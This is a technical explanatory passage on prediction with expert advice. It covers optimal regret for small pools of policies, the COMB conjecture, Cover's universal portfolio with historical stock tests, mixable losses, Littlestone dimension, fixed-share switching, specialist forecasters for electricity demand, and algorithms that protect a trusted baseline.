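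### Exact values for small pools

Hedge's bound for two policies is 0.59√T, nearly 50% larger than Cover's optimum. Gravin and colleagues looked for the optimal agent and opponent in other small pools of policies. They worked mostly with a game that stops with probability δ after each round, so its expected length is about 1/δ rounds. Because the chance of stopping never changes, neither side needs to adjust its play to the number of rounds left.

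An optimal opponent gives all policies the same expected loss in every round, whatever their records. Every agent has the same expected loss against such an opponent, so regret depends only on the policies' losses. It is the expected gap between the average policy's total loss and that of the leader, the policy with the lowest total. While one policy leads alone, its expected loss in the next round equals the average policy's, so the gap stays the same on average. When policies are tied for the lead, one of them moves ahead if their next losses differ, so the gap grows on average. The opponent therefore maximizes regret by making the top two policies tie as often as possible.

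In the limit of long games, the optimal regret solves a differential equation, which is simple for two policies. Measure regret in units of √(expected length). Let f(x) be the final regret under best play when the agent's regret is currently x against the leading policy and 0 against the other. Then

f(x) = x + ½ f″(x).

The first term is the regret if the game stopped immediately, and the second is the extra regret the opponent can still expect to add. At a tie the agent follows both policies equally, so the slope f′(0) is ½. Since f can't grow exponentially, the solution is f(x) = x + exp(−√2 x)/(2√2). The regret from a tied start is f(0) = 1/(2√2) = √2/4.

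The slope also gives the agent's strategy, which is to follow the leader with probability 1 − ½ exp(−√2 x). If the expected length is 10,000 rounds and one policy is 50 ahead, the agent follows the other one 25% of the time. This equals the trailing policy's chance of finishing ahead if a fair coin decides every remaining round. Gravin and colleagues prove that following each policy with its probability of finishing ahead is also optimal for three policies, with the optimal opponent in place of the coin. They also show that no version of Hedge, and no mixture of versions with different learning rates, plays this way.

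The exact values known so far, with each regret rounded to a whole number, are:

| Policies | Optimal regret / √(expected length) | Random end, expected length 10,000 | Known length of 10,000 | Hedge's bound, known length of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | √2/4 ≈ 0.354 | 35 | 40 | 59 |
| 3 | √2/3 ≈ 0.471 | 47 | 53 | 74 |
| 4 | π/(4√2) ≈ 0.555 | 56 | 63 | 83 |
| 5 | 45π²/(512√2) ≈ 0.613 | 61 | 69 | 90 |

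Gravin and colleagues derived the values for two and three policies in the random-ending game. Bayraktar, Ekren and Zhang (2019) solved the four-policy case in *On the asymptotic optimality of the comb strategy*. Two teams independently solved the five-policy case. Calder and Drenska (2026), in *An explicit solution of the five-expert prediction PDE*, used a partly computer-assisted proof, and Bayraktar, Ekren and Kolliopoulos (2026), in *Prediction with Five Experts and Geometric Stopping*, reached the same value with more probabilistic methods.

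Regret is lower in the random-ending game because it grows with the square root of the length, and the average of √length is less than the square root of the average length. Calder and Drenska (2026) report in *On prediction from expert advice with more than five experts* that, for up to five policies, regret in the known-length game is exactly 2/√π (about 1.13) times regret in the random-ending game.

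In a small pool of policies, the best possible bound is larger if it must hold at every moment and the agent doesn't know when the game will end. Harvey, Liaw and colleagues (2020) prove in *Optimal anytime regret with two experts* that for two policies, the best possible bound at every time t is about 0.65√t, compared with 0.40√T when the length T is known. The difference disappears in large pools. Calder and Drenska cite a 2026 algorithm by Cai and colleagues whose regret at every time t has the leading term √(t ln N / 2), the same as for Hedge with a known length.

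### The COMB conjecture

For up to four policies, one simple strategy is optimal for the opponent in the limit of long games. It ranks the policies by their records so far and tosses a fair coin. On heads, the odd-ranked policies lose 0 and the even-ranked policies lose 1. On tails, the losses swap. The strategy is called COMB because the alternating losses, listed by rank, look like the teeth of a comb. The top two policies always receive different losses, so the gap between them changes in every round.

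Gravin and colleagues conjectured that COMB is asymptotically optimal for a pool of any size. They had computed optimal opponents numerically and found that with four or more policies, the opponent's exact best move could depend on the sizes of the gaps as well as the ranking. But with four policies, the gap sizes seemed to stop mattering as games got longer, and Bayraktar, Ekren and Zhang later proved this.

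In the same year as that proof, Chase (2019) reported evidence against the conjecture in *Experimental Evidence for Asymptotic Non-Optimality of Comb Adversary Strategy*. In computations for five policies, a strategy that pits ranks 1 and 3 against ranks 2, 4 and 5 did better than COMB. Calder, Drenska and Mosaphir (2024), in *Numerical solution of a PDE arising from prediction with expert advice*, solved the limiting equation numerically for up to 10 policies and also found COMB suboptimal for five or more.

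The exact five-policy solution confirms this. Calder and Drenska prove that Chase's rival strategy is optimal whatever the gaps between the policies. COMB is strictly worse except when the top two policies are tied and the third and fourth are also tied. Bayraktar and colleagues find the same exceptions.

This result doesn't quite refute the original conjecture, which is about a game that starts with all policies tied, a position where COMB is optimal. To refute it, one must also show that COMB leads the game away from such positions often enough to reduce the regret by a noticeable fraction. Calder and Drenska say they have proved this for five or more policies and will publish the proof in a companion paper.

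With six or more policies, the opponent can't rely on the ranking alone. Calder and Drenska prove that no strategy that always advances the same ranks is optimal in every position, whether the game has a known length or a random end. Choosing among several such strategies with fixed probabilities doesn't help either. Their proof eliminates the candidates in three steps:

1. If the lowest-ranked policies fall far enough behind, they hardly affect the game. A strategy that is optimal everywhere for six policies must therefore treat the top five in a way that is optimal for five. Only Chase's strategy qualifies, so ranks 1 and 3 must be on one side and ranks 2, 4 and 5 on the other.
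2. When one policy is far ahead of the rest, an optimal fixed strategy can put at most one other policy on the leader's side. Rank 3 already has that place, so rank 6 and everything below it must be on the other side.
3. The one remaining candidate, ranks 1 and 3 against all the others, fails when three tied policies lead a tied group of all the rest. If it were optimal everywhere, the value of the game would have to curve more sharply along these positions than the limiting equation allows.

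COMB's failure matters little for large pools. Calder and Drenska cite a proof by Kobzar, Kohn and Wang that in long games of known length, COMB is at least as powerful as a fully randomized opponent. When N is large, random losses force a regret close to √(T ln N / 2). Hedge's regret never exceeds that bound, so COMB must also be nearly optimal for large N.

Nobody has identified the optimal opponent or the exact value of the game for six or more policies. The opponent's choice must depend on how far apart the policies are. For six policies, the optimal regret in the random-ending game is between 0.615 and 0.706 times √(expected length), and for 10 policies it is between about 0.72 and 0.89 times that. Nobody knows whether the factor of 2/√π between known and random lengths still holds exactly for any pool of six or more policies.

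## How does the investment version work, and when is the price only logarithmic?

Hedge's regret can grow with √T because an agent that must follow one policy at a time loses, in expectation, the weighted average of the policies' losses. But if an investor divides her money among N managers, her regret, measured in the logarithm of wealth, has a limit that doesn't depend on how long she invests.

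### Splitting capital and leaving it alone

The investor gives each manager 1/N of her capital and doesn't touch it again. If manager i multiplies his money by S(i) over T periods, her total wealth grows by the average of the S(i). An average of nonnegative numbers is at least 1/N of the largest, so

final wealth ≥ (best manager's wealth) / N,

where "best manager's wealth" means what she would have had if she had given him everything. If the best of 10 managers multiplies his money by 50, she multiplies hers by at least 5, even if the other nine lose everything.

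To turn this into a regret bound, let the loss in each period be the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the factor by which capital grew. Total loss is then minus the logarithm of final wealth, and

**regret ≤ ln N.**

For 10 managers, the regret bound is 2.3, whether they invest for 10 periods or 10 million. A regret of 2.3 still means ending with a tenth of the best manager's money, so the bound is mainly a guarantee about growth rates. Over 1,000 periods, a tenfold shortfall reduces growth by about 0.23% per period.

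Although the investor does nothing, the successful managers come to hold a larger share of her wealth. Each manager's share is proportional to S(i), which equals exp(−his total log loss), so the shares are Hedge's weights with η = 1. Hedge's agent incurs the average of the policies' losses, but the investor's loss is minus the logarithm of the managers' average growth factor. This is the mix loss from Hedge's proof, so the gap that could add η/8 per round is zero, and only the (ln N)/η term remains. The losses also don't need to lie in a known range. A manager who goes bankrupt has an infinite log loss, but the investor loses only the money he still held for her.

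No strategy can guarantee a regret below ln N for every pool of N managers. Suppose a bookmaker takes bets on k coin tosses, paying double for a correct call and nothing for a wrong one. Each of N = 2^k managers bets everything on a different sequence, so one of them always ends with 2^k times his money. Any investor who bets on these tosses ends, on average over all the sequences, with what she started with. She therefore makes no profit on at least one sequence, where her regret is at least ln 2^k = ln N.

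### Capital shares as Bayesian probabilities

The same arithmetic applies to probability forecasts. Suppose an agent starts by giving each of N forecasters a probability of 1/N of being right. After each day, Bayes' rule multiplies each forecaster's probability by the chance he gave to what happened, then rescales the results to add up to 1, so these probabilities change exactly as the managers' shares of wealth do. The agent announces the average of the forecasts, weighted by these posterior probabilities.

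Say forecaster A gives an 80% chance of rain every day and forecaster B gives 40%. It rains on two days and stays dry on the third:

| Day | Agent's probability that A is right | Agent's chance of rain | Outcome | Probability the agent gave it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.600 | rain | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.667 | rain | 0.667 |
| 3 | 0.800 | 0.720 | dry | 0.280 |

The agent's three probabilities multiply to 0.112, which is the average of A's product, 0.128, and B's, 0.096. The agent's product equals the forecasters' average for any sequence, because each day's rescaling cancels when the daily probabilities are multiplied. An average of N such products is at least 1/N of the largest, so the agent's total log loss exceeds the best forecaster's by at most ln N.

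This bound holds even if none of the hypotheses is true, whereas textbook justifications of Bayes' rule usually assume that one is. If rainy and dry days alternate, A and B are both wrong about the weather, but the agent still finishes within ln 2, or about 0.69, of the better one. The posterior probabilities then reflect only how well each hypothesis has predicted. The bound covers the agent's forecasts, not any actions it bases on them.

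In *Sequential Prediction of Individual Sequences Under General Loss Functions*, Haussler, Kivinen and Warmuth (1998) connect log loss with data compression because it closely tracks the number of bits needed to encode the outcomes. With 1,024 forecasters, the mixture needs at most 10 bits more than the best forecaster, which is also the number of bits needed to name that forecaster in advance.

### Which losses allow a constant regret

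Log loss isn't the only loss for which regret can stay constant. Vovk found a general condition, now known as mixability.

Suppose the forecasters and the agent each announce a number between 0 and 1, and the agent weights the forecasters as Hedge does. As in Hedge's proof, the total mix loss is at most (ln N)/η above the best forecaster's total loss. If the agent can always find a single forecast that loses no more than the mix loss, whatever the outcome, its regret is also at most (ln N)/η. A loss is mixable if, for some fixed η, such a forecast exists for every set of forecasters' predictions and weights.

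Take two equally weighted forecasters, one announcing 0 and the other 1. Whatever happens, one of them loses 0 and the other loses 1, whether the penalty is the distance from the outcome (absolute loss) or its square. With η = 2, the mix loss is

−½ ln((1 + exp(−2))/2) ≈ 0.283.

Under square loss, the agent can forecast 0.5 and lose only 0.25. Under absolute loss, a forecast of p loses p if the outcome is 0 and 1 − p if it is 1. These add up to 1, so the agent loses at least 0.5 on one of the outcomes. A smaller η doesn't help, because the mix loss approaches 0.5 as η shrinks but stays below it.

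The difference comes from the curvature of the loss. Under square loss, a compromise between two extremes has a lower loss than their average, and this reduction offsets the loss from not knowing whom to trust. Absolute loss is linear, so a compromise gives no such reduction. Neither does picking one whole policy at random to follow, because the agent's expected loss is linear in the probabilities it assigns to the policies.

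For mixable losses, the regret bound is c ln N, where c depends on the loss. *Tight worst-case loss bounds for predicting with expert advice* (Haussler, Kivinen and Warmuth, 1994) shows that c is 1 for log loss and ½ for square loss, and proves that no algorithm can achieve a smaller constant when N and T are both large. With 10 forecasters, regret under square loss is at most about 1.15. For absolute loss, c is infinite, and the √(T ln N) rate from the coin-flip lower bound applies.

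Haussler and colleagues also link the slow rate to ties between forecasts. If the chance of rain is q, the best forecast under square loss is q itself. Under absolute loss, the best forecast is 0 when q is below ½ and 1 when it is above, and at exactly ½ every forecast is equally good. When q is near ½, a tiny error in estimating it can therefore move the agent's forecast from one extreme to the other. For smooth losses, they prove that if any value of q has more than one best forecast, worst-case regret must grow nearly as fast as √T, or faster. Their results give no bounds for a few unusual losses that have no such ties but still have an infinite c.

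### Investing in every fixed mix at once

A constant-rebalanced portfolio restores each asset to a fixed fraction of total wealth after every period. This means selling some of whatever has just risen and buying what has fallen. With two assets, the portfolio is described by a single number b between 0 and 1, the fraction of wealth in the first asset.

Cover (1991), in *Universal Portfolios*, applied the capital-splitting idea to all these portfolios. His universal portfolio divides the starting capital evenly among all values of b and never moves money between them. Wong (2015), in *Universal portfolios in stochastic portfolio theory*, describes it as a buy-and-hold portfolio of portfolios. In practice the investor holds a single portfolio, which in each period is the average of all the values of b, weighted by the wealth each would have reached by then.

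The pool of portfolios is infinite, so the ln N bound is useless. The proof instead uses the fact that portfolios close to the best one do almost as well.

1. Let b* be the best portfolio in hindsight and S* its final wealth, starting from 1. Choose a number a between 0 and 1, and consider portfolios that invest a fraction 1 − a of their money like b* and the rest in any other mix of the two assets.
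2. In each period, such a portfolio grows by at least 1 − a times as much as b* does, because the rest of its money can't be worth less than zero. After T periods it has at least (1 − a)^T × S*.
3. These portfolios fill an interval of length a, so a fraction a of the starting capital does at least this well. This is true for every a between 0 and 1.
4. The average of (1 − a)^T over all a from 0 to 1 is 1/(T + 1).

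Therefore

**universal wealth ≥ S* / (T + 1),**

and the regret in log wealth is at most ln(T + 1). For 10,000 periods, that is about 9.2.

The bound improves if the investor puts more of the starting capital into portfolios that hold almost entirely one asset. Cover and Ordentlich's *Universal Portfolios with Side Information* shows that, with two assets, the investor then keeps at least 1/(2√(T + 1)) of the best portfolio's wealth. Each additional asset multiplies this fraction by 1/√(T + 1). With 10 assets and 200 periods, the guaranteed fraction is only about one part in 46 billion, so logarithmic regret can still mean a large loss of money.

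### Cash and a volatile stock

*On-Line Portfolio Selection Using Multiplicative Updates* (Helmbold, Schapire and colleagues, 1998) illustrates rebalancing with cash that never changes in value and a stock that alternately halves and doubles. Neither asset gains value over two periods. An investor who restores an even split after every period multiplies her wealth by 3/4 when the stock halves and by 3/2 when it doubles, a gain of 12.5% every two periods. No other constant-rebalanced portfolio does better on this sequence.

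The universal portfolio also starts with an even split. After the stock first halves, portfolios with more cash are ahead, so the average moves to 44% stock. When the stock doubles, the average returns to 50%. The investor has gained 8.3% in these two periods, compared with 12.5% for the best portfolio. Over longer periods, the results per unit of starting capital are:

| Periods | Stock alone | Best rebalanced portfolio | Universal portfolio | Guaranteed by the T + 1 bound |
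|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 3.25 | 2.34 | 0.15 |
| 200 | 1 | 130,000 | 34,500 | 650 |

After 20 periods, the theorem guarantees the investor only 15% of her starting capital. The guarantee doesn't reach the full starting capital until period 74. From then on it grows quickly, because the best portfolio's wealth grows exponentially while the divisor T + 1 grows only linearly. The universal portfolio does much better than its guarantee here because many portfolios near the even split also grow fast.

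The order of the periods does not affect the final wealth, because it does not affect the wealth of any single constant-rebalanced portfolio. Cover notes that the crash of 1929 would therefore do no more damage than the same bad days scattered among good ones.

### Prices, commissions and the choice of benchmark

The proof compares the investor with b* on the same price changes. If her own trades move prices, following b* would have led to different price changes, so the bound no longer shows what she would have earned by following b*.

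Trading costs weaken the bound only slightly. *Universal Portfolios With and Without Transaction Costs* (Blum and Kalai, 1999) gives a simple analysis that extends to a commission charged as a fixed percentage. In the proof above, a portfolio near b* has to trade slightly more than b* does to keep its own fractions, so a commission of c on each purchase raises the divisor from T + 1 to (1 + c)T + 1. For a 1% commission and 200 periods, the divisor rises from 201 to 203.

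But the benchmark pays commissions too, which may make rebalancing unprofitable. Suppose a stock alternately rises by 3% and falls back to its old price. Every two days, an investor who rebalances daily to half stock and half cash gains about 0.022% and moves about 1.5% of their wealth between the two. A commission of about 1.5% on the money moved would cancel the gain. Cover suggests trading only when the holdings have drifted far enough from the recommended ones. A flat fee per trade is harder to analyze, because the best benchmark may then rebalance only on some days. Helmbold and colleagues suspect that finding the best set of days is computationally hard.

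The benchmark must also be worth matching. If returns are independent draws from a fixed distribution, no strategy has a higher long-run growth rate than the best constant-rebalanced portfolio. If the market's behavior changes over time, the best fixed mix may perform poorly. When one asset dominates throughout, the best mix holds only that asset, and the investor incurs the regret without any gain from rebalancing.

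Cover writes that the case for his method depends almost entirely on accepting this benchmark as a natural goal. He also points to the economist Paul Samuelson, who defended utility theory against the growth-rate approach. Samuelson held that an investor whose attitude to risk differs from the one implied by log wealth may reasonably prefer slower growth, however long she invests.

### Tests on historical prices

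Cover tested the universal portfolio on pairs of stocks from the New York Stock Exchange over the 22 years ending in 1985, with daily trading and no transaction costs. He chose one pair, Iroquois Brands and Kin Ark, for their volatility. The two stocks rose by factors of 8.9 and 4.1, respectively. The best constant-rebalanced portfolio held 55% Iroquois and grew by a factor of 73.6, while the universal portfolio grew by a factor of 38.7.

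Very little of this gain was guaranteed. The data cover more than 5,000 trading days, so the T + 1 bound guarantees a final wealth of less than 1.5% of the starting capital. But Cover's calculation used only 21 portfolios, spaced 5 percentage points apart, so the simple bound for N managers applies and guarantees growth by a factor of 73.6/21, or 3.5. That is still less than either stock earned. The rest of the gain arose because many portfolios far from the best mix also did well on these data. For example, holding 80% Iroquois gained a factor of 37.5.

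Helmbold and colleagues ran a different algorithm on the same pairs. Their exponentiated gradient update, or EG, keeps one number per stock, the fraction of wealth it holds there. After each day it multiplies that number by exp(η × the stock's growth factor / the portfolio's growth factor), then rescales. These are the factors by which each strategy multiplied its starting capital, with η = 0.05 for EG:

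| Pair of stocks | Better stock | Best rebalanced portfolio | Universal portfolio | EG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iroquois and Kin Ark | 8.9 | 73.7 | 40.0 | 70.9 |
| Commercial Metals and Kin Ark | 52.0 | 144.0 | 78.4 | 110.2 |
| Commercial Metals and Meicco | 52.0 | 103.0 | 74.0 | 97.9 |
| IBM and Coca-Cola | 13.4 | 15.1 | 14.2 | 14.9 |

EG earned more than the universal portfolio in every case, though its guarantee is far weaker. For two stocks and 5,000 days, its bound on regret in log wealth is at least 41 even in the calmest market, compared with 8.5 for the universal portfolio. Helmbold and colleagues suggest that a sharper analysis of EG might give a better bound, or that the universal portfolio might earn less on ordinary price histories in exchange for protection against strange ones.

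EG was also much faster to compute. The standard way of averaging over portfolios takes time that grows exponentially with the number of stocks. For nine stocks over the 22 years, it took about 9.5 hours. With the 12 most volatile stocks, EG multiplied the initial wealth by 150, the universal portfolio by 81 and the best rebalanced portfolio by 174.

These tests are weak evidence about what an investor could have earned. They ignore commissions, although both strategies trade every day. The 36 available stocks all had prices for the full 22 years, which excludes companies that failed during that time. The large gains came from volatile stocks that moved almost independently, whereas IBM and Coca-Cola tended to move together, so rebalancing them gained little.

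The end date also matters. In a test with Gulf, HP and Schlumberger, EG finished ahead of all three stocks. But if the test had stopped around day 4,500, after a steep rise in Schlumberger, holding only Schlumberger would have beaten EG. The best rebalanced portfolio up to that day was entirely Schlumberger, while the best one over the full period held only 22% in it.

### Benchmarks that change over time

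One response to a changing market is to compare the investor with a benchmark portfolio whose fractions can change. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove that logarithmic regret is then generally impossible. Let d be the number of assets and P the total change in the benchmark's fractions over T rounds. Up to constant factors, the worst-case regret is at least the smaller of √(dTP) and T. They also give an algorithm that matches this bound up to logarithmic factors.

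In the hard cases, the benchmark keeps nearly all its money in one asset and tiny stakes in a few others that rarely pay. On some days one of the others is the only asset that pays, so an investor who holds too little of it loses almost everything. The set of rarely paying assets worth holding changes from time to time. The benchmark moves very little money each time, but the investor has to find the new set from scratch.

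The regret stays close to logarithmic if the benchmark changes only occasionally. With S changes of any size, it is at most of order d(1 + S) ln(dT). Zhang and colleagues achieve this by adding a "fixed-share" step to the universal portfolio. After every period, this step redistributes a small part of the capital over all portfolios, so a portfolio that has done poorly can recover quickly when conditions start to favor it.

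An investor who expects one change at an unknown time can split her capital over possible starting times instead. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, do this to detect when a deployed machine learning model starts to receive different data from before. Their monitor is an imaginary gambler who bets against the hypothesis that nothing has changed. While that hypothesis is true, no bet is favorable, so the chance that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 100 times its starting value is at most 1%. The monitor can therefore raise an alarm at that level. (Because the monitor estimates normal behavior from a sample, this figure also depends on the sample being representative.)

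A gambler who bets from the start may lose a lot of money before the change and then have to win it back. Liu and colleagues instead reserve some capital for every possible starting time and hold it as cash until then. If the change comes after t observations, splitting the capital this way lowers the gambler's log wealth by about ln t (8.3 for t = 4,000), plus a smaller term of order ln ln t. In their experiments, changes came after 4,000 to 8,000 normal observations, and the monitor detected them two to five times faster than earlier methods. They also prove that no monitor with the same lifelong limit on false alarms can have a detection delay that grows more slowly than ln t for all t, even if it knows exactly what the data look like before and after the change.

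## Which rivals does the guarantee cover, and are they worth matching?

Hedge's bound compares an agent only with the policies in its pool. Suppose ten policies make yes-or-no predictions for 10,000 rounds, and even the best of them is wrong 9,000 times. Hedge guarantees at most 9,107 expected mistakes. The agent has low regret, but would have done much better by tossing a coin. Always saying the opposite of the best policy would have led to only 1,000 mistakes, but that strategy isn't in the pool, so it isn't counted when measuring regret.

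The agent can fix this by adding the opposite of every policy to its pool. Doubling the pool to 20 policies raises the regret bound from 107 to 122, but it lowers the guaranteed maximum number of mistakes from 9,107 to 1,122.

### What a larger pool costs

Adding policies can only lower the best policy's loss, but it always raises Hedge's regret bound, √(T ln N / 2). Going from 10 policies to 1,000 adds 79 to the bound over 10,000 rounds. The guarantee therefore improves only if the best new policy's total loss is more than 79 below the best old one's, or about 0.8 per 100 rounds. In a game of only 100 rounds, the gap would have to be about 8, so large pools are better suited to long games.

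A large pool of policies can still increase regret when the data are favorable. Mourtada and Gaïffas prove that for any algorithm choosing among N policies, there is a distribution where the losses are independent draws and one policy is better than the rest by Δ on average, yet the algorithm's regret is at least (ln N)/(256Δ) once the game is long enough.

Because ln(1/weight) replaces ln N when the starting weights are unequal, the agent can even use an infinite list of policies. It could give the policy in position i a weight of 1/(i(i + 1)), which makes the weights ½, 1/6, 1/12 and so on. These add up to 1. With η = √(8/T), the regret against policy i is at most

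√(T/8) × (1 + ln(i(i + 1))).

Over 10,000 rounds, the bound is 60 for the first policy and 524 for the thousandth. The agent should therefore put the policies it finds most plausible near the top of its list.

### Infinite pools

No list can hold a separate policy for every number between 0 and 1, so this method doesn't cover every infinite pool. For yes-or-no questions, the Littlestone dimension determines which pools an agent can learn from.

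Suppose each policy is a rule that answers 0 or 1 to every possible question, and the agent hears the question before it answers. In a tree of questions, the answer to each question determines the next one. A pool of policies *shatters* the tree if, for every path from top to bottom, some policy in the pool gives all the answers along that path. The Littlestone dimension, d, is the depth of the deepest full tree that the pool shatters.

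An opponent can use this tree to force d mistakes on any deterministic agent. The opponent asks the question at the top, declares the agent's answer wrong, follows the branch for the answer it declared right, and repeats. At the bottom, the agent has made d mistakes and some policy has made none.

If one policy is perfect, an agent can guarantee at most d mistakes by discarding every policy that has been wrong and choosing its answers as follows. For each possible answer to the current question, it computes the dimension of the policies that would survive if that answer were right, and it chooses the answer with the larger dimension. Each mistake then lowers the dimension by at least 1. If a mistake left the dimension unchanged, both groups of survivors would have the same dimension as the current pool, and placing the current question above their two shattered trees would give a shattered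 tree one level deeper than that dimension allows.

*Robust Online Learning* (Ashkezari, 2026) proves a more general version in which an opponent can distort the questions before the agent sees them. If no policy is perfect, the lowest regret an agent can guarantee is of order √(dT), up to logarithmic factors.

A pool of N policies has a dimension of at most log₂ N, because a tree of depth d has 2^d paths and each path needs its own policy. An infinite pool can also have a small dimension. One example is the set of policies that each answer 1 to a single question and 0 to all others. The agent can answer 0 until its first mistake, which identifies the right policy.

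Learning fails for a pool as simple as thresholds. Each question is a number between 0 and 1, and the policy with threshold a answers 1 if the number is at least a. The opponent first asks about ½. If the agent answers 1, the opponent declares that the answer is 0, which leaves the thresholds above ½, and then asks about ¾. If the agent answers 0, the opponent declares that the answer is 1 and asks about ¼. Each question halves the range of surviving thresholds, so some threshold is always right even if the agent is wrong in every round. Randomizing doesn't help the agent, because the opponent can pick each answer by tossing a coin. The agent then makes T/2 mistakes on average over T rounds, and some threshold still makes none.

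This attack needs extreme precision. By the twentieth round, the opponent has to place its questions about a millionth apart, so a little noise defeats it. Suppose the opponent can only choose an interval of width 0.01, and chance then picks the question uniformly from that interval. The agent can run Hedge on a grid of thresholds:

1. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into a million equal cells and use the upper end of each cell as a policy. Over 10,000 rounds, Hedge's regret against the best of these is at most 263.
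2. Any other threshold disagrees with the upper end of its cell only on questions that fall in that cell. Each question falls in a given cell with a probability of at most 0.0001, whatever happened before.
3. If n questions fall in a given cell, the average of 2^n is at most 1.0001^10,000, which is less than e. Adding up all the cells, the average of 2^(largest n) is less than e million, so the largest n averages at most 21.4.

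The agent's expected regret against the best of all thresholds is therefore at most about 284, compared with 5,000 when the opponent has perfect precision.

### Rivals that switch policies

When conditions change during the game, a sequence of policies may do much better than any single one. Plain Hedge adapts slowly to such changes. If policy A loses 1,000 more than policy B in the first half, A must then lose 1,000 less than B before their weights are equal again.

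The agent could treat every sequence as a separate policy, but there are far too many to track. The *fixed-share* algorithm, which Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth published in 1998, gets the same effect with only N weights. After Hedge's usual update, every policy gives up a fraction α of its weight, and the agent divides the proceeds equally:

new weight of i = (1 − α) × (weight of i) + α × (average weight of all policies).

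This is equivalent to running Hedge on all sequences with unequal starting weights. Imagine building a sequence at random. The first policy is a uniform draw from the pool. In each later round, the sequence keeps its current policy with probability 1 − α and otherwise draws a new one from the whole pool. The probability of a particular sequence with k switches is at least

(1/N) × (α/N)^k × (1 − α)^(T − k − 1).

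Replacing ln N in Hedge's bound with the logarithm of 1 over this weight gives

regret ≤ [(k + 1) ln N + k ln(1/α) + (T − k − 1) ln(1/(1 − α))] / η + ηT/8.

The best α is k/(T − 1), the rate at which the rival sequence switches. With 10 policies, 10,000 rounds and the best η, the bound is 107 for no switches, 272 for one, 722 for ten and 1,991 for a hundred. Trying to match sequences with ten switches is therefore worthwhile only if the best of them beats the best single policy by more than about 600.

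Fixed share keeps each policy's share of the total weight at or above α/N. With the settings for ten switches, a policy with a terrible record can therefore catch up with the leader's weight after gaining only about 32 points on it.

The agent has to choose α for a particular number of switches. An alternative is to aim for low regret on every stretch of consecutive rounds at once. To do this, the agent runs a separate learner on each of many overlapping intervals and gives each learner weight only during its own interval. *Strongly Adaptive Online Learning with Time-Varying Movement Costs* (Jacobsen, Qiu et al., 2026) extends this approach to agents that incur a penalty whenever they change their decision. If the penalty has a known upper limit, the agent's regret on any stretch, including these penalties, grows roughly with the square root of the stretch's length.

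### Policies that speak only on some rounds

A forecasting model built for winter may have no useful forecasts for July. It makes sense to compare the agent with such a specialist only on the rounds when the specialist makes a forecast.

A small change to Hedge makes this possible. In each round, the agent follows only the active policies, in proportion to their weights, and leaves the weights of inactive policies unchanged. After the usual update, it rescales the active policies' weights so that their total is the same as before the round. An inactive policy's share of the total weight therefore stays the same. The regret against each policy, counted over the rounds in which it is active, is at most (ln N)/η + ηT/8, as in the ordinary game.

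*Forecasting electricity consumption by aggregating specialized experts* tests methods of this kind on electricity demand in Slovakia and France. The Slovakian data cover the hour before noon on 1,095 days from 2005 to 2007 and include 35 forecasters whose inner workings were unknown. The French data cover every half hour of 320 days in 2007 and 2008 and include 24 models, with forecasts for the next 24 hours due at noon each day. Twelve of the French models gave no forecasts in summer, and eight gave none at times such as the days around public holidays.

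Median demand was 703 megawatts in the Slovakian data and 56.3 gigawatts in the French data. These are the root mean square errors, with the learning rates that worked best in hindsight:

| Forecast | Slovakia (MW) | France (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| Even average of the active forecasters | 31.1 | 0.724 |
| Best single forecaster, when active | 30.4 | 0.782 |
| Best fixed mix of forecasters | 29.2 | 0.683 |
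| Hedge, aiming at the best forecaster | 30.5 | 0.718 |
| Hedge, aiming at the best mix | 28.2 | 0.629 |

In France, the best single forecaster was not worth matching, because an even average had a smaller error. (Part of the difference arose because the specialists were more active in difficult periods.)

To aim at the best mix, the agent defines a policy's loss as the rate at which the combined forecast's loss would have changed if the agent had given that policy slightly more weight, rather than as the policy's own error. A mix's loss under these rates is linear in the weights, so Hedge's proof applies. Because the squared error is convex, the regret against any fixed mix is no larger than the regret measured with these rates.

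In both countries, this version had a smaller error than the best fixed mix, which was possible because its weights kept changing. Fixed share reduced the error further, to 27.0 megawatts in Slovakia and by about 5% in France.

The French models came from three families with 15, 8 and 1 members. Giving each family a third of the starting weight raised the largest ln(1/weight) from 3.2 to 3.8, which made the worst-case bound slightly weaker. Yet the error fell from 0.718 to 0.684 for the version designed to match the best forecaster, and hardly changed for the version designed to match the best mix.

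The theorem explains little of this success. For the version that aims at the best mix, a learning rate of about 0.00000002 minimized the worst-case bound on the Slovakian data. The best rate in practice was 5,000 times larger. The theoretical rates produced forecasts close to an even average. The researchers therefore tried many rates in parallel and always used the one with the best record so far. This worked almost as well as knowing the best rate in advance, but it has no proven guarantee.

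### Protecting a trusted baseline

An agent may care about one rival more than the others. A hospital testing a learning system, for example, may insist that the system do about as well as standard care. An agent that always follows such a baseline has no regret against it but may fall far behind better policies. Giving the baseline a large starting weight in Hedge isn't enough, because the regret bound still includes the term ηT/8 even when ln(1/weight) is almost zero.

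In 2008, Eyal Even-Dar and colleagues showed that an agent can keep its regret against a fixed baseline constant, however long the game, while its regret against the best policy still grows at a rate close to √T. Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World*, point out that such methods need a regret budget in advance and don't benefit from friendly data. Their algorithm, COMPASS-Hedge, sets the budget as it goes. It mixes the baseline with Hedge and gives Hedge more weight only after the baseline has done badly:

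1. The agent starts with a small budget for Hedge's regret and gives Hedge a weight of about 1 divided by the budget. The baseline gets the rest.
2. If the baseline falls behind the best policy by more than twice the budget, the agent doubles Hedge's weight in the mix and restarts Hedge.
3. If Hedge's own regret exceeds the budget, the agent at least doubles the budget and returns Hedge to a low weight.

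Suppose the budget is 100, so Hedge starts with about 1% of the weight. Hedge can't fall more than about 100 behind the baseline without exceeding its budget, so the agent risks about 1 point. If the baseline falls 200 behind the best policy, Hedge must be about 100 ahead of the baseline, and the agent has gained about 1 point. The agent then doubles Hedge's weight to 2% and risks 2 points, then doubles it to 4% and risks 4 points, and so on. Its earlier gains of 1 + 2 + 4 + ... nearly cover the amount currently at risk.

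The number of budgets and the number of doublings within each budget both grow no faster than log T, so the regret against the baseline is of order log² T. The regret against the best policy is of order √(T ln N) × log² T, or of order (ln N) × log² T / Δ if the losses are independent draws and the best policy leads by Δ on average.

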